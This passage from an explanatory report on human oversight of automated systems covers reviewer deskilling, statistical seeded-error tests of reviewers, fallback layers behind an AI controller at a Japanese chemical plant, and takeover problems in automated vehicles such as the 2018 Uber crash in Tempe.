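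But the participants often went against the model. Even when it graded one applicant well above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, little more often than by chance. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe the problem as algorithm aversion (distrust of the machine) rather than automation bias. Participants overrode the fair model partly to favour the kind of applicant they preferred.

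The payments may partly explain why the warning had so little effect. Participants in human resources earned more if the person they hired solved more sums in five minutes, and those in banking earned more if their borrower repaid more. Most participants would have maximized their earnings by always following the model, whichever model they had. They therefore had a financial reason to accept advice they knew was discriminatory, as a loan officer with a sales target might. In later interviews, participants said they put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness, and asked for clearer guidance on when to override.

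### Skill loss

A reviewer also has to notice what the machine fails to flag, which requires the skill to do the task unaided. Bainbridge argued that this skill fades with disuse. Researchers can test her argument in colonoscopy, because doctors can perform it with or without software that marks suspected growths on the video.

Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced AI software. The 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma (a growth that can become cancerous) in 28.4% of examinations before (226 of 795) and 22.4% after (145 of 648). The study was observational, so it cannot show that the software caused the fall. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, notes that seasonal variation, a longer trend or a change in the mix of patients could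 also explain it. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, gave a similar warning in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025).

In a Norwegian trial, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI (*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*). They measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

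| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The software helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. Neither group's results differed significantly between the periods before and after AI, so Pedersen and colleagues found no sign of skill loss or lasting improvement. However, their 95% interval for the experienced doctors includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%. Three of the seven inexperienced doctors also performed 25 or fewer examinations after losing the software. All the doctors went through the phases in the same order, so other changes over time could have hidden an effect.

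Skill loss among reviewers is therefore plausible but unproven. An easy precaution is to have reviewers handle some cases without the machine. This keeps them in practice and shows whether their unaided results are getting worse.

### Changes to the reviewer's task

Making errors easier to correct seems to help. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI suggestions while labelling data. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort. People with a more favourable attitude to AI also made fewer corrections. If a claims system lets reviewers approve a decision with one click but requires a written justification to reject it, they will probably approve some decisions to save effort.

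A company can also make reviewers decide before they see the machine's answer. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites earlier research in which this reduced over-reliance. But the reviewer then has to do the whole task, so the company loses most of the time the machine was supposed to save. Suppose deciding first doubles the $12 cost of reviewing an invoice and cuts the share of errors that reviewers miss from 30% to 10%. For a $5,000 invoice, the extra $12 is worth spending only if the chance of error is above 1.2%. A company could reserve the slower method for its riskiest cases.

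*What is Human in Judgment* (2026) compared people at the US Military Academy at West Point with the general public. Participants made their own identification before seeing an AI's advice. They switched to a wrong answer on that advice in 9.0% of cases in one sample and 3.9% in the other. These rates are far lower than the radiologists' error rates, but the task was different and everyone in the study decided first, so the gap is only weak evidence of how much deciding first helped.

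The evidence is mixed on whether explanations help reviewers catch machine errors. *Trusting the Tool* cites research in which explanations increased over-reliance, and other research in which they reduced it when checking the machine's answer was easier than solving the problem alone. *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests*, a Parliament Magazine article by researchers, describes an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even with an explanation of how the algorithm worked and several rounds of practice. Participants in the Joint Research Centre's experiment saw how each characteristic had affected an applicant's grade, but still followed the discriminatory model as often as the fair one.

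An explanation is probably most useful when it points the reviewer to something they can check. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (Lonkar, 2026) proposes showing reviewers the part of the original document from which the software read each value. A reviewer can then see that the software has read "1,250.00" as "12,500.00", or has put a payment in the wrong column. A paragraph on why $12,500 is a plausible amount would not help the reviewer catch either error.

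Smaller caseloads and second reviewers may help too, but a company would have to measure the effect on its own staff. Kahn and colleagues list workload, time pressure and stress among the factors that can reduce or worsen automation bias. A second reviewer helps less if both reviewers tend to miss the same errors, and should at least decide without seeing the first reviewer's answer.

### Why an override rate proves little

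A low override rate is as hard to interpret as a record with no overrides. If reviewers override 10 of 1,000 decisions, the software may have made 10 mistakes and the reviewers caught them all, or it may have made 100 and they let 90 through.

If p is now the share of decisions the software gets wrong, and w is still the share of correct decisions that reviewers overturn,

override rate = p(1 − m) + (1 − p)w

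The override rate alone cannot determine the three unknown numbers. A high rate is no more reassuring than a low one, because the reviewers may be overturning good decisions. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, the professionals often went against the discriminatory model's advice, but its bias still affected whom they chose.

A company that has measured m and w can rearrange the formula to estimate how often the software is wrong:

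p = (override rate − w) / (1 − m − w)

If reviewers override 3% of the software's decisions, miss 10% of its errors and overturn 2% of its correct decisions, its estimated error rate is about 1.1%. At the same override rate, the estimate rises to 2.1% if reviewers miss half of all errors. It rises about as much, to 2.2%, if they still miss 10% of errors but overturn only 1% of correct decisions.

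Lonkar proposes that companies report seven measures of their reviewers' work. The paper is theoretical, so Lonkar did not measure any of them on real reviewers.

| Measure | What it describes |
|---|---|
| Review rate | The share of cases that go to a person |
| Review time | How long a person spends on a case |
| Correction yield | How often a review leads to a correction |
| False-accept rate | The share of machine errors that reviewers accept (m) |
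| False-correction rate | The share of correct outputs that reviewers change (w) |
| Agreement between reviewers | How often reviewers reach the same answer on the same case |
| Unresolved-case rate | The share of cases that reviewers cannot settle |

The false-accept rate is the best way to tell an accurate system from an inattentive reviewer. The other measures are harder to interpret. A ten-second review may come from an expert or from someone who barely looked. Two reviewers will agree perfectly if both approve everything. A low correction yield, like a low override rate, could mean that the software is good or that the reviewers are careless.

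To calculate the false-accept rate, the company has to know which outputs were wrong. It can have experts recheck a random sample of past decisions, but if the software is wrong 1% of the time, 1,000 rechecked decisions will contain only about 10 errors. Planting known errors produces more evidence for the same effort.

### How a seeded test works

Suppose an airport wants to know how often its X-ray screeners miss a weapon. Real weapons are too rare to give an answer, so the airport inserts false ones into the scans:

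1. Security staff build a library of images of knives and other banned items, some of them partly hidden behind ordinary objects.
2. At random times, software adds one of these images to the scan of a real bag. It does so rarely enough that screeners don't learn to expect it.
3. The screener decides whether to stop the bag, without knowing that the image is false.
4. The software records the decision and then reveals the false image, so that nobody searches for a knife that isn't there.
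5. The screener examines the original scan again, because the bag could still contain a real weapon.
6. The airport counts the false weapons that screeners caught and missed. It also counts how often they stopped harmless bags, since a screener who stopped every bag would catch every weapon.

A bank or insurer can plant errors among its reviewers' cases in the same way (the UK's data protection regulator calls one version "mystery shopping"), but it has to make sure the errors never take effect. If a reviewer approves a false payment, for instance, another control has to block it before any money leaves the bank.

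### How many seeded errors are enough

Suppose the screeners catch 54 of 60 fake weapons, or 90%. With so few tests, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 80% to 95%, so the airport cannot rule out that its screeners miss one weapon in five.

If invoice reviewers had the same result, it would be precise enough for the company to set the review trigger. With the earlier costs for a $5,000 invoice, the threshold is 0.34% if reviewers miss 5% of errors and 0.40% if they miss 20%, so a more exact figure would hardly change which invoices they review. But the result would not be precise enough for the company to promise a customer or an insurer that its reviewers catch at least 90% of errors.

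The total can also hide large differences between people. If ten screeners each saw six false weapons, the team would catch 54 out of 60 if nine of them caught everything and the tenth caught nothing. Six tests per person are too few to identify weak reviewers reliably. Even someone who catches all six could, at 95% confidence, be missing as many as 39% of errors.

Proving a very low failure rate takes many more tests. If reviewers really missed 1% of errors, the chance of their catching n in a row would be 0.99ⁿ, which first falls below 5% at n = 299. A company therefore needs about 300 seeded errors without a single miss to claim, with 95% confidence, that its reviewers miss fewer than 1%. If it wants to allow for one miss, it has to plan 473 tests from the start. Lonkar gives the general formula for a test with no failures, where η is the highest acceptable failure rate and α is 5% for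 95% confidence:

n ≥ log α / log(1 − η)

A limit of 0.1% would take about 2,995 tests. If a team reviews 200 cases a day and one in every hundred is a seeded error, it needs about 150 working days to complete even 299 tests.

Comparing two conditions also takes many tests. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the share of errors reviewers catch, from 90% on quiet days to 80% on busy ones, a company would need about 200 seeded errors for each kind of day.

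These calculations assume that each test is independent. Lonkar warns against treating several pages of one bank statement, or several invoices from one supplier's template, as separate evidence. Similarly, planting the same misplaced decimal point in each of 300 invoices would mostly test whether reviewers notice that kind of error.

### Are seeded errors too artificial?

The main objection to seeded tests is that planted errors are unlike real ones. Someone who invents an error may make it too obvious, or may never think of the strange mistakes that software makes. Planting errors also makes errors more common, which may keep reviewers unusually alert. If the software is wrong once in 1,000 cases and the company plants an error in one case in 100, its reviewers see about eleven times as many errors as usual. This problem is much worse in the medical experiments, where 30% of the suggestions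 to the radiologists and half of the recommendations to one group of physicians were wrong.

A company can make planted errors more realistic by reusing mistakes its own software has made, with the names and dates changed. It can also have experts recheck a random sample of ordinary cases to see whether reviewers catch real errors about as often as planted ones. If planted errors keep reviewers alert, the company can continue the tests permanently, so that it measures the catch rate under the same conditions as everyday work. Tests with planted errors don't help with kinds of error that are still undiscovered, because nobody can plant them.

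A company learns more from a poor result than from a good one. If reviewers miss 40% of planted errors that an expert would consider obvious, they are unlikely to do better with subtle real ones, and the company has good reason to change the review. If they catch 98%, the company knows only that they can catch errors like the ones it planted.

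## A chemical plant run by an AI controller

A company can test its invoice reviewers by planting errors, because they check many cases every day. Operators in a chemical plant might have to take over from an automatic controller only a few times a year, and one slow response can cause a fire. Plants therefore have several protections in case the controller fails, and engineers have to check whether this rarely used equipment would still work. An AI controller makes this harder when it does a job no simpler machine can do, because the fallback is then an operator who may be out of practice.

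### The distillation column at Yokkaichi

A distillation column at Yokkaichi in Japan separates butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber, from substances with similar boiling points. JSR owned the plant until April 2022, when it sold the business that is now ENEOS Materials. If the liquid level in the column swings, the butadiene may be impure. The plant saves steam by heating the column partly with waste heat from other processes, but the supply of waste heat varies. A sudden shower can also destabilize the process by cooling the equipment.

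Conventional automation could not manage two of the column's valves, so operators set them by hand. In Hydrocarbon Processing's *The Impact of AI on Industry* (2023), Hiroshi Tanoguchi, a vice president of the control-system maker Yokogawa, said that they had to do this around the clock.

Yokogawa gave control of the two valves to an AI that learns by reinforcement learning, in which software tries out actions and comes to prefer those that earn the most reward. The AI practised on a simulator of the plant for about 30 rounds of trial and error, according to Kenji Hasegawa, another Yokogawa vice president, in Chemical Processing's *Full-Scale Distillation Control Project Demonstrates Process Autonomy Using Artificial Intelligence*. Engineers then checked the AI against past operating records and live data, and asked veteran operators whether they were satisfied with its instructions.

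At first the AI only suggested settings, and the operators were in the loop. The *Summary of Reliability Assessment Practical Examples* (Liaison Council of Three Ministries on Disaster Prevention of Petroleum Complexes, 2021) describes an operator judging whether each setting is appropriate and making the final decision. From 17 January to 21 February 2022, the AI moved the valves directly, with the operators on the loop. Yokogawa (2022) reported that the operators basically only had to monitor it, and that everything the column produced in those 35 days met the quality standard.

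The operators could stop the AI and go back to normal operation. In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, an interview with the plant's staff, one of them recalls several phone calls from operators asking if it was OK to stop it. They were nervous because the AI moved the valves in ways they had never thought of. An operator can't easily tell a clever adjustment from the first sign of a fault, and a phone call uses up part of the time budget. It seems better to let operators switch off such a controller without asking, since a needless delay could do far more harm than a needless stop, which wastes some steam.

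The AI resumed control after a maintenance shutdown, and the companies announced its formal adoption in March 2023. Yokogawa (2023) reported almost a year of stable control while outdoor temperatures varied by about 40°C. It also reported that the AI used 40% less steam than manual control. That figure covers only the steam used to maintain the liquid level, so the percentage saving for the whole plant must be smaller. The AI keeps the level within 5% of the target, and the staff would like to reach 2%.

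Yokogawa (2025) later announced that several AI agents were controlling a more hazardous process, the removal of acid gas, at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. Acid gas typically includes poisonous hydrogen sulphide. In the first results, steam and amine use fell by 10–15% (amine is the liquid that absorbs the acid gas) and power use fell by about 5%. A detailed evaluation was still under way.

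### Who reported the results

All these performance figures come from Yokogawa and its customers. The two trade-press pieces are an interview with one Yokogawa vice president and an article by another. The research papers that Yokogawa cites for its algorithm are about a model of a vinyl acetate plant, so they do not confirm what happened at Yokkaichi.

Tanoguchi said that Yokogawa also checked the AI against Japanese government guidelines on reliability. But a Yokogawa manager who started the project and the customer's head of production engineering had sat on the committee that wrote guidelines of this kind. They presumably had relevant expertise, but following those guidelines is not the same as an outside check. Tanoguchi said that the industry needs third-party guidelines.

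The original test aimed for at least 30 days under AI control before a scheduled shutdown. By the calculation used for seeded errors, 35 days without a failure rules out, with 95% confidence, only failures that happen more often than about once every 12 days. A full year without a failure would rule out those more frequent than about once every four months. The companies did not report how often operators stopped the AI, or whether anyone deliberately switched it off to test the fallback.

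It is also unclear how long any one version of the AI has run. In its 2023 announcement, Yokogawa said the same control model could stay in use after the plant was modified during a shutdown. In the later interview, Yokogawa described a new, more stable version that started in April 2022, after the shutdown that followed the 35-day test. Both statements can be true if they refer to different shutdowns. But if the new version replaced the old one in April, the plant no longer uses the software that ran in the 35-day test.

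### The layers behind the controller

Suppose the AI lets too much steam into the column and the pressure starts to rise. A typical plant has five layers that could deal with it, in this order:

1. The AI controller should correct its own mistake by closing the steam valve a little. Software limits keep its settings within a safe range.
2. The basic control system, which runs the rest of the plant by fixed rules, can reject the AI's settings and control the valve itself.
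3. An alarm alerts the operator, who can switch off the AI and cut the steam by hand.
4. The safety instrumented system, which has its own sensors, logic and shut-off valves, cuts the steam at a fixed pressure, whatever the AI or the operator is doing.
5. A relief valve opens under the force of the pressure itself and releases vapour, usually to a flare. It needs no power or software.

The layers have to be independent, unlike those of the vapour recovery unit that overflowed. An overview of Japan's plant-safety guidelines from the Fire and Disaster Management Agency describes a safety system that is separate from the AI's input, processing and output. The separate input is easy to overlook, but if the AI and the safety system share a pressure sensor that sticks at a normal reading, neither will react to a rise in pressure.

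At Yokkaichi the AI works through Yokogawa's ordinary control system, so operators can use the screens they already know. The plant also kept its existing safety functions, including the interlocks that block unsafe actions. But a crash of the control system could disable the AI, the basic controller and many of the alarms together, leaving the safety system and the relief valve to protect the column.

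Those two layers prevent fires and explosions, but not impure butadiene or wasted steam. They also act only when a limit is reached. An AI that ran the column too close to a limit could cause repeated shutdowns, and each one would depend on the safety system working.

### How control passes when the AI fails

Suppose the AI's software crashes. The control system expects a regular signal from it, and when the signal does not arrive within a few seconds, the health check fails. The control system then stops accepting settings from the AI and freezes the valve where it is, say 42% open.

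The basic controller then takes over, starting from 42% because it kept copying the valve's actual position while the AI was in charge. Otherwise it might have calculated its own setting, say 60%, and suddenly opened the valve further. Engineers call a handover without such a jump *bumpless transfer*. Finally, the operator's screen shows that the AI is off, why it is off and what now controls the valve.

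The operator needs the reason because it changes what to do next. After a software crash, the sensors still work, so the basic controller can work normally. If the check failed because the level sensor is stuck, the basic controller may be relying on the same sensor, so the operator has to hold the valve still and read the level from another instrument.

An AI that keeps running normally in conditions it was not trained on is harder to detect. The Liaison Council describes another Japanese project, by ENEOS and the AI company Preferred Networks, in which the AI's settings go straight to the plant. The developers required the AI to report when it was in an "unknown field" and to limit how often it misclassified unfamiliar conditions as familiar.

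The Yokkaichi plant can't really hand over to a basic controller, because conventional control could not manage the two valves. Going back to normal operation presumably means operators set them by hand again. In its account of the 35-day test, Yokogawa lists planned responses to AI malfunctions but does not describe them, so an outsider can't tell whether the valves freeze or what the operator sees. Other plants are likely to have the same problem with handover, because Yokogawa offers its AI for the difficult control points that still need manual intervention, where quality depends on skilled operators. Tanoguchi guessed that 50–70% of control points run without such intervention, though he had no accurate figures.

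When a valve is frozen, the operator has limited time to act. Suppose the column's level gauge reads 50% when the AI fails, and the reading then rises by one percentage point a minute. An alarm sounds at 65%, and the safety system shuts the column down at 80%. An operator who learns of the failure immediately has 30 minutes before the shutdown, while one who learns of it only from the level alarm has 15.

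### How often a dormant protection fails

A safety system may have nothing to do for years. If its shut-off valve seizes in the open position, nobody knows until someone tests it or the plant needs it. Engineers estimate the chance that it will not work when needed with a simple formula:

average probability of failure on demand ≈ λT / 2

Here λ is the rate of dangerous failures that go undetected in normal running, and T is the time between the *proof tests* that would reveal them. The chance that the system is broken is close to zero just after a test and rises steadily to about λT just before the next one, so the average is about λT/2. The approximation holds while λT is small.

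Suppose λ is 2 in a million per hour, or one failure in about 57 years. A year has 8,760 hours, which gives these results:

| Time between tests | Average probability of failure | Fails about | Safety integrity level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.009 | 1 time in 114 | SIL 2 |
| 5 years | 0.044 | 1 time in 23 | SIL 1 |

Safety integrity levels (SILs) come from the international standards for safety systems, including IEC 61511 for the process industries. SIL 1 covers average probabilities of failure from 0.1 down to 0.01, SIL 2 from 0.01 to 0.001 and SIL 3 from 0.001 to 0.0001. The same valve, sensor and logic therefore drop from SIL 2 to SIL 1 if the plant tests them every five years instead of every year. (Frequent tests can't earn a level by themselves, because the standards also set requirements for how engineers design and build the system.)

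The formula holds only if every test finds every fault. Suppose the yearly test finds only 90% of them, perhaps because technicians check the electronics without fully closing the valve, and the rest stay hidden until an overhaul every ten years. The hidden faults alone add almost 0.009, raising the total to about 0.017, so the system is only SIL 1 despite yearly testing. People can also leave a safety device inoperative, as they did with the switch at Buncefield.

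An operator responding to an alarm gets much less credit than a good safety system. For fuel depots, the Process Safety Leadership Group assumes that an ordinary alarm combined with an operator's response fails at least one time in ten, which puts the combination at the bottom edge of SIL 1 at best.

Even so, operators make a large difference to the accident rate. Suppose a column has one serious upset a year, operators correct nine out of ten, and the safety system has to deal with the tenth. Leaving the relief valve aside, a safety system tested yearly would let an accident through about once in 1,140 years. With tests every five years, it would let one through about once in 230 years. The rate would be the same if the plant kept the yearly tests but its operators, after years of watching the AI, could correct only half the upsets. No ordinary proof test would reveal that loss of skill.

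The AI doesn't appear in the formula, because a separate safety system fails at the same rate whatever controls the column. But the AI does affect how often the safety system has to act. If it halved or doubled the number of upsets, the number of accidents would also halve or double.

### The December 2025 guidance

In December 2025 CISA and ASD's ACSC, the American and Australian government cybersecurity agencies, issued guidance on AI in *operational technology*, the computers that control physical equipment. The US National Security Agency, the FBI and agencies from five other countries helped write it.

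The agencies advise plants to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop. Taken literally, that counts against the Yokkaichi controller, which moves valves without anyone's approval. Elsewhere, the agencies accept that some AI will control equipment directly. They urge caution because problems can grow before operators know about them, and they recommend using safety thresholds and readings from other sensors to determine when a person steps in. This advice seems more workable for a distillation column, because the controller would save operators little work if they had to approve every valve movement.

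They are firmer about language models, which they say "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings. Yokogawa's controller is not a language model, and the plant's existing safety functions remain in place behind it.

The agencies want every process that uses AI to be able to revert to conventional automation or manual control. Plants should set thresholds for switching back and add AI failures, including how to bypass the AI, to their emergency procedures. They should specify in contracts when AI features can be switched off, and keep control of the switching themselves. Testing should begin on equipment built for the purpose, then move to realistic setups with real hardware, and finally to the live plant. Yokogawa followed a broadly similar sequence, from simulator to adviser to direct control.

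The agencies warn that operators may lose the manual skills they need when an AI fails. They suggest training people to check the AI against other evidence, such as a vibration sensor or their own senses. However, they do not say how quickly operators should regain control or how often a plant should practise. A plant could nominally follow most of the advice even if nobody had tried its fallback procedure for five years.

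The agencies state in a disclaimer that none of this is binding, but process safety law is. In the United States, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration's process safety rule requires plants that hold large amounts of dangerous chemicals to write emergency shutdown procedures, inspect and test safety equipment, review changes before making them and give operators refresher training at least every three years. Giving an AI control of two valves would almost certainly count as a change that needs review. But the rule dates from 1992 and doesn't mention AI, so a plant can comply without showing that its operators can manage without an AI. IEC 61511 is a voluntary standard, although a contract can require it and inspectors can use it as a measure of good engineering practice.

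### Practising without the AI

One proposal from the AI safety community would turn the advice about manual control into a test. A plant would have to prove that it could run for 72 hours without its AI and that its operators could reach stable manual control within a set time, such as 30 minutes. It would have written triggers for switching the AI off or reducing it to an adviser, such as corrupted data or an operator's sense that something is wrong, and console operators could act on them without asking anyone. After a failure, the AI would return first as an adviser, while people ran the unit and compared its suggestions with their own decisions.

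Written triggers and clear authority take little effort to set up, and they might have made the phone calls at Yokkaichi unnecessary. The case for the two time limits is weaker. Part of it is a hypothetical tabletop exercise in which the operators of a distillation column expect to regain control in 15 to 30 minutes but need considerably longer, and a junior operator realises that they have never run the column without the AI. The exercise shows what a drill might uncover but gives no evidence of what happens in real plants. The closest real measurements, from the colonoscopy studies, are inconclusive.

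Thirty minutes is also the wrong target for many processes. In the illustration above, the safety system shuts the column down 30 minutes after the AI fails, so a crew that took 30 minutes would pass the test but act too late to prevent the shutdown. The limit for that column should be nearer 20 minutes, while a large tank that fills slowly might allow hours. Each plant has to work out the limit from its own time budget.

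The 72-hour requirement protects production more than safety. If the crew at a chemical plant can't run a column by hand, they can usually shut it down until the AI is restored. That loses production, and shutdowns and restarts carry their own risks, but being able to stop the column safely is the most urgent need. Requiring three days of manual operation is more reasonable where stopping would harm people outside the plant, as it might at a waterworks or a gas plant that supplies power stations.

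The direct cost of drills is small. If the AI saves 40% of the steam, the column needs two-thirds more steam without it, but one 72-hour drill a year gives up only about 0.8% of the annual saving. If four crews each ran the column by hand for four hours twice a year, the drills would total 32 hours and give up about 0.4%. Every crew would also get practice, while a single 72-hour drill might miss whoever was off shift. A tank of impure butadiene could easily cost more than all the extra steam.

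Safety is the more serious objection, since a drill on a live column can cause the kind of upset it prepares people for. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the column averages one upset a year under the AI and would average ten under manual control. A 72-hour drill raises the yearly total to about 1.07. If operators correct half the upsets without practice and nine in ten with it, the drill still lengthens the average time between accidents from about 230 years to about 1,060. The plant would be safer even if the drill only cut the share of upsets that operators fail to correct from 50% to 46%. The benefit is the weak point in this calculation, because nobody seems to have measured how much a drill improves operators' performance with an AI-controlled column.

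A plant can begin testing, at little risk, whether its crews can take over from the AI in time. It probably already has a simulator, because the AI learned on one, and crews can practise there with the AI switched off while someone times them. But a simulator leaves out unforeseen faults, as Bainbridge noted, and the AI's training had the same gap. Crews therefore also need some live practice, in calm weather, with the safety system active and a limit agreed beforehand at which they hand back to the AI or shut down. If a crew needs 40 minutes on the simulator but would have only 20 on the real column, the plant should fix that before any live practice.

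Several AI agents coordinate their work at Fadhili, and a failed server or a cyberattack could disable them all at once. Drills at a plant like this would have to include that case. A crew that had only practised losing one agent at a time would not know whether it could run the unit without any of them.

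## Automated vehicles: handing control to a driver or a remote operator

The driver of an automated car may have a few seconds to take over from a failed controller, while the crew of a chemical plant may have half an hour. Some automated cars no longer have a driver, and the companies that operate them rely on remote staff who respond when a car requests help. A death in Arizona in 2018 and a power cut in San Francisco in 2025 show how each kind of human backup can fail.

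### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV that Uber was using to test its automated driving system killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A safety driver, an employee whose job was to watch the road and take over in an emergency, was in the driver's seat. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The SUV was travelling at about 44 mph (71 km/h) when its radar first detected the woman.

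| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | The radar detected the woman, and the software classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 | The lidar, a laser sensor, detected an unknown object, which the software expected to stay still |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | The classification switched several times between vehicle and unknown object |
| 2.6 | The software classified her as a bicycle, and soon predicted that it would travel along the next lane |
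| 1.5 | The software classified her as an unknown object partly in the SUV's lane, and planned to steer around it |
| 1.2 | The software classified her as a bicycle directly in the SUV's path, and a one-second pause on braking began |
| 0.2 | The pause ended, an alert sounded and the software planned a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | The safety driver turned the wheel |

Each time the classification changed, the software discarded the object's earlier positions, so it could not detect that the woman was walking steadily across the road. Its designers had also not accounted for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

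Uber had added the one-second pause because it worried that false alarms could make the car brake violently. During the pause, the software checked the hazard again and the safety driver was supposed to step in, although she got no alert. If hard braking could still prevent a crash after the pause, the car would brake at up to 7 metres per second squared. Otherwise it would sound an alert and slow down gradually, even if braking hard would have made the crash less severe.

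A car braking at 7 metres per second squared needs about 28 metres to stop from 44 mph. The SUV covered that distance in 1.4 seconds, so it was just too late to stop when the software recognized the emergency. Removing the pause would have helped little by itself, because Uber also limited how quickly the braking could build up. By a rough calculation, immediate braking within that limit would have reduced the impact speed from 39 mph to about 35 mph, while immediate full braking would have reduced it to about 18 mph.

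The NTSB found that the safety driver had a clear line of sight to the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact, which left about four seconds to notice her and start braking. It concluded that an attentive driver would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. The safety driver's phone account was streaming a television show throughout the trip. Video from a camera in the car showed that she spent 34% of the time the SUV was moving looking down towards where she had put her phone. She looked down 6 seconds before the impact, looked up about 1 second before it, and braked 0.7 seconds after it.

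### How Uber supervised its safety drivers

The NTSB found that the probable cause of the crash was the safety driver's failure to monitor the road, and that Uber's poor supervision had contributed. Uber banned phones and filmed its safety drivers, but managers seldom watched the recordings. They usually did so only after someone had reported a possible violation, and they kept no record of how often they checked. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had watched this driver's recordings before the crash. She had driven the route 73 times in autonomous mode, and Uber had rewarded her for her overall performance at the end of 2017.

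Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber caught 18 safety drivers breaking the phone rule. It dismissed nine and retrained the others. The Tempe centre alone employed 254 safety drivers. Uber did not know how many recordings the managers had watched, so it could not tell whether it had caught most of the offenders or a small fraction.

In autumn 2017 Uber also stopped putting a second employee in each car. Until then, one person had watched the road while another made notes on a laptop. Uber replaced the laptop with a simpler tablet, gave both jobs to the safety driver, and used the change to run more test cars. The NTSB found that this made the driver's job more demanding and removed a backup. The job was also monotonous, because the route was an 11-mile loop that Uber's cars had already driven about 50,000 times. By the time of the crash, the SUV had been on public roads for 39 minutes,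 longer than the half-hour Bainbridge thought people could keep watching when little happens.

The Volvo had its own automatic emergency braking, which might have been an independent safety layer, but it switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Volvo and Uber considered the two systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no mechanism for prioritizing conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements with its own system on. The SUV avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. These results are probably optimistic, because Volvo assumed the sensors worked perfectly and the SUV was going slightly faster than 43 mph, the highest speed at which the pedestrian system was designed to work.

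When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put two employees in each car, monitored their attention in real time, left Volvo's braking switched on, and removed the one-second pause. These changes still depended on a trained employee being in the car, but a carmaker that sells automated cars to the public has to plan for drivers it can't train or supervise.

### Regulation 157 and the minimum-risk manoeuvre

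The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets the conditions for approving cars with an automated lane-keeping system, which steers, accelerates and brakes while the driver attends to something else. It first took effect in January 2021, and a United Nations treaty record (2020) lists 57 parties. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022), later amendments raised the maximum speed to 130 km/h and added provisions on lane changes, emergency vehicles and data collection.

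Control passes from the car to the driver in four steps:

1. While it is driving, the system checks that the driver is available, for instance that they are in the seat and awake.
2. If the system is about to reach a situation it can't handle, such as the end of a motorway, it issues a *transition demand*, which tells the driver to take over. It does the same if the driver no longer seems available.
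3. The system keeps driving for a set time while it waits for the driver.
4. If the driver does not respond, the system carries out a *minimum-risk manoeuvre*, which slows the car to a stop and warns other traffic.

If the driver is asleep, the car should therefore stop. The system also has to deal with sudden dangers itself, since a driver reading a message can't respond in time. The regulation's 2021 text, as reproduced by Lexploria, a legal research service, requires the system to keep a minimum distance from the car in front, equal to the automated car's speed multiplied by a time gap. At 130 km/h, a two-second gap works out to about 72 metres. If another car cuts in, the system should restore the distance without braking harshly, unless it needs to make an emergency manoeuvre.

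On a motorway, other drivers may run into a car that stops in its lane, so the hard shoulder is usually a better place to stop. A system that can change lanes may be able to stop there, but only if the road has a shoulder and there is a gap in the traffic.

### Taking the wheel and understanding the road

If a system gives the driver ten seconds to take over, a car at 130 km/h travels 361 metres in that time. Most drivers could probably put their hands on the wheel within ten seconds. The safety driver in Tempe had to take over once earlier in the trip, about 19 minutes before the crash, and did so three seconds after an alert that the system was disengaging. That is only one takeover, by a trained employee who had driven the route many times, and it doesn't show how well she understood the traffic around her when she took the wheel.

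If the driver had again needed three seconds, she could have stopped in time only if an alert had sounded at least 4.4 seconds before the impact. At that point the software had classified the pedestrian as a stationary object outside the SUV's path. A system that alerted drivers to every such object would sound constantly, and drivers would soon ignore it.

A driver who looks up from a film also has to find out which lane the car is in, what is behind it and why it is handing over control. The plant operators Bainbridge described came in early to gain this kind of understanding, but a driver has to gain it while the car is moving. Timing how long the driver takes to touch the wheel does not measure this, so researchers should also record when the driver first checks the mirrors, when they first make a correct move, and how long their steering stays unsteady. In a simulator, researchers can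 pause the drive, blank the screen and ask the driver where the other vehicles are.

The minimum-risk manoeuvre protects a driver who doesn't respond, but not one who takes the wheel before understanding the traffic. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 19 out of 20 drivers take the wheel after three seconds but need 15 seconds to understand the traffic, and that the twentieth doesn't respond at all. The 19 switch the automation off when they take the wheel, then steer for 12 seconds through traffic they don't fully understand. For the twentieth, the car stops safely after ten seconds. Making the system wait 20 seconds would not help the 19, because they would still take the wheel after three. To protect them, the car would have to keep assisting after the driver took over, or check that the driver had looked at the road before it gave up control.

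Experiments should report the slowest drivers' response times as well as the average. If the system waits ten seconds for the driver to take over, an average of four seconds would seem to leave enough time, even if one driver in 20 needed twelve. Participants also need a realistic distraction, because a volunteer waiting for the alert will respond faster than a commuter halfway through an email.

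### Waymo and the San Francisco power cut

Waymo's taxis drive themselves, with nobody in the driver's seat to take over, and send questions to remote staff in uncertain situations. The staff answer questions about particular situations, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025).

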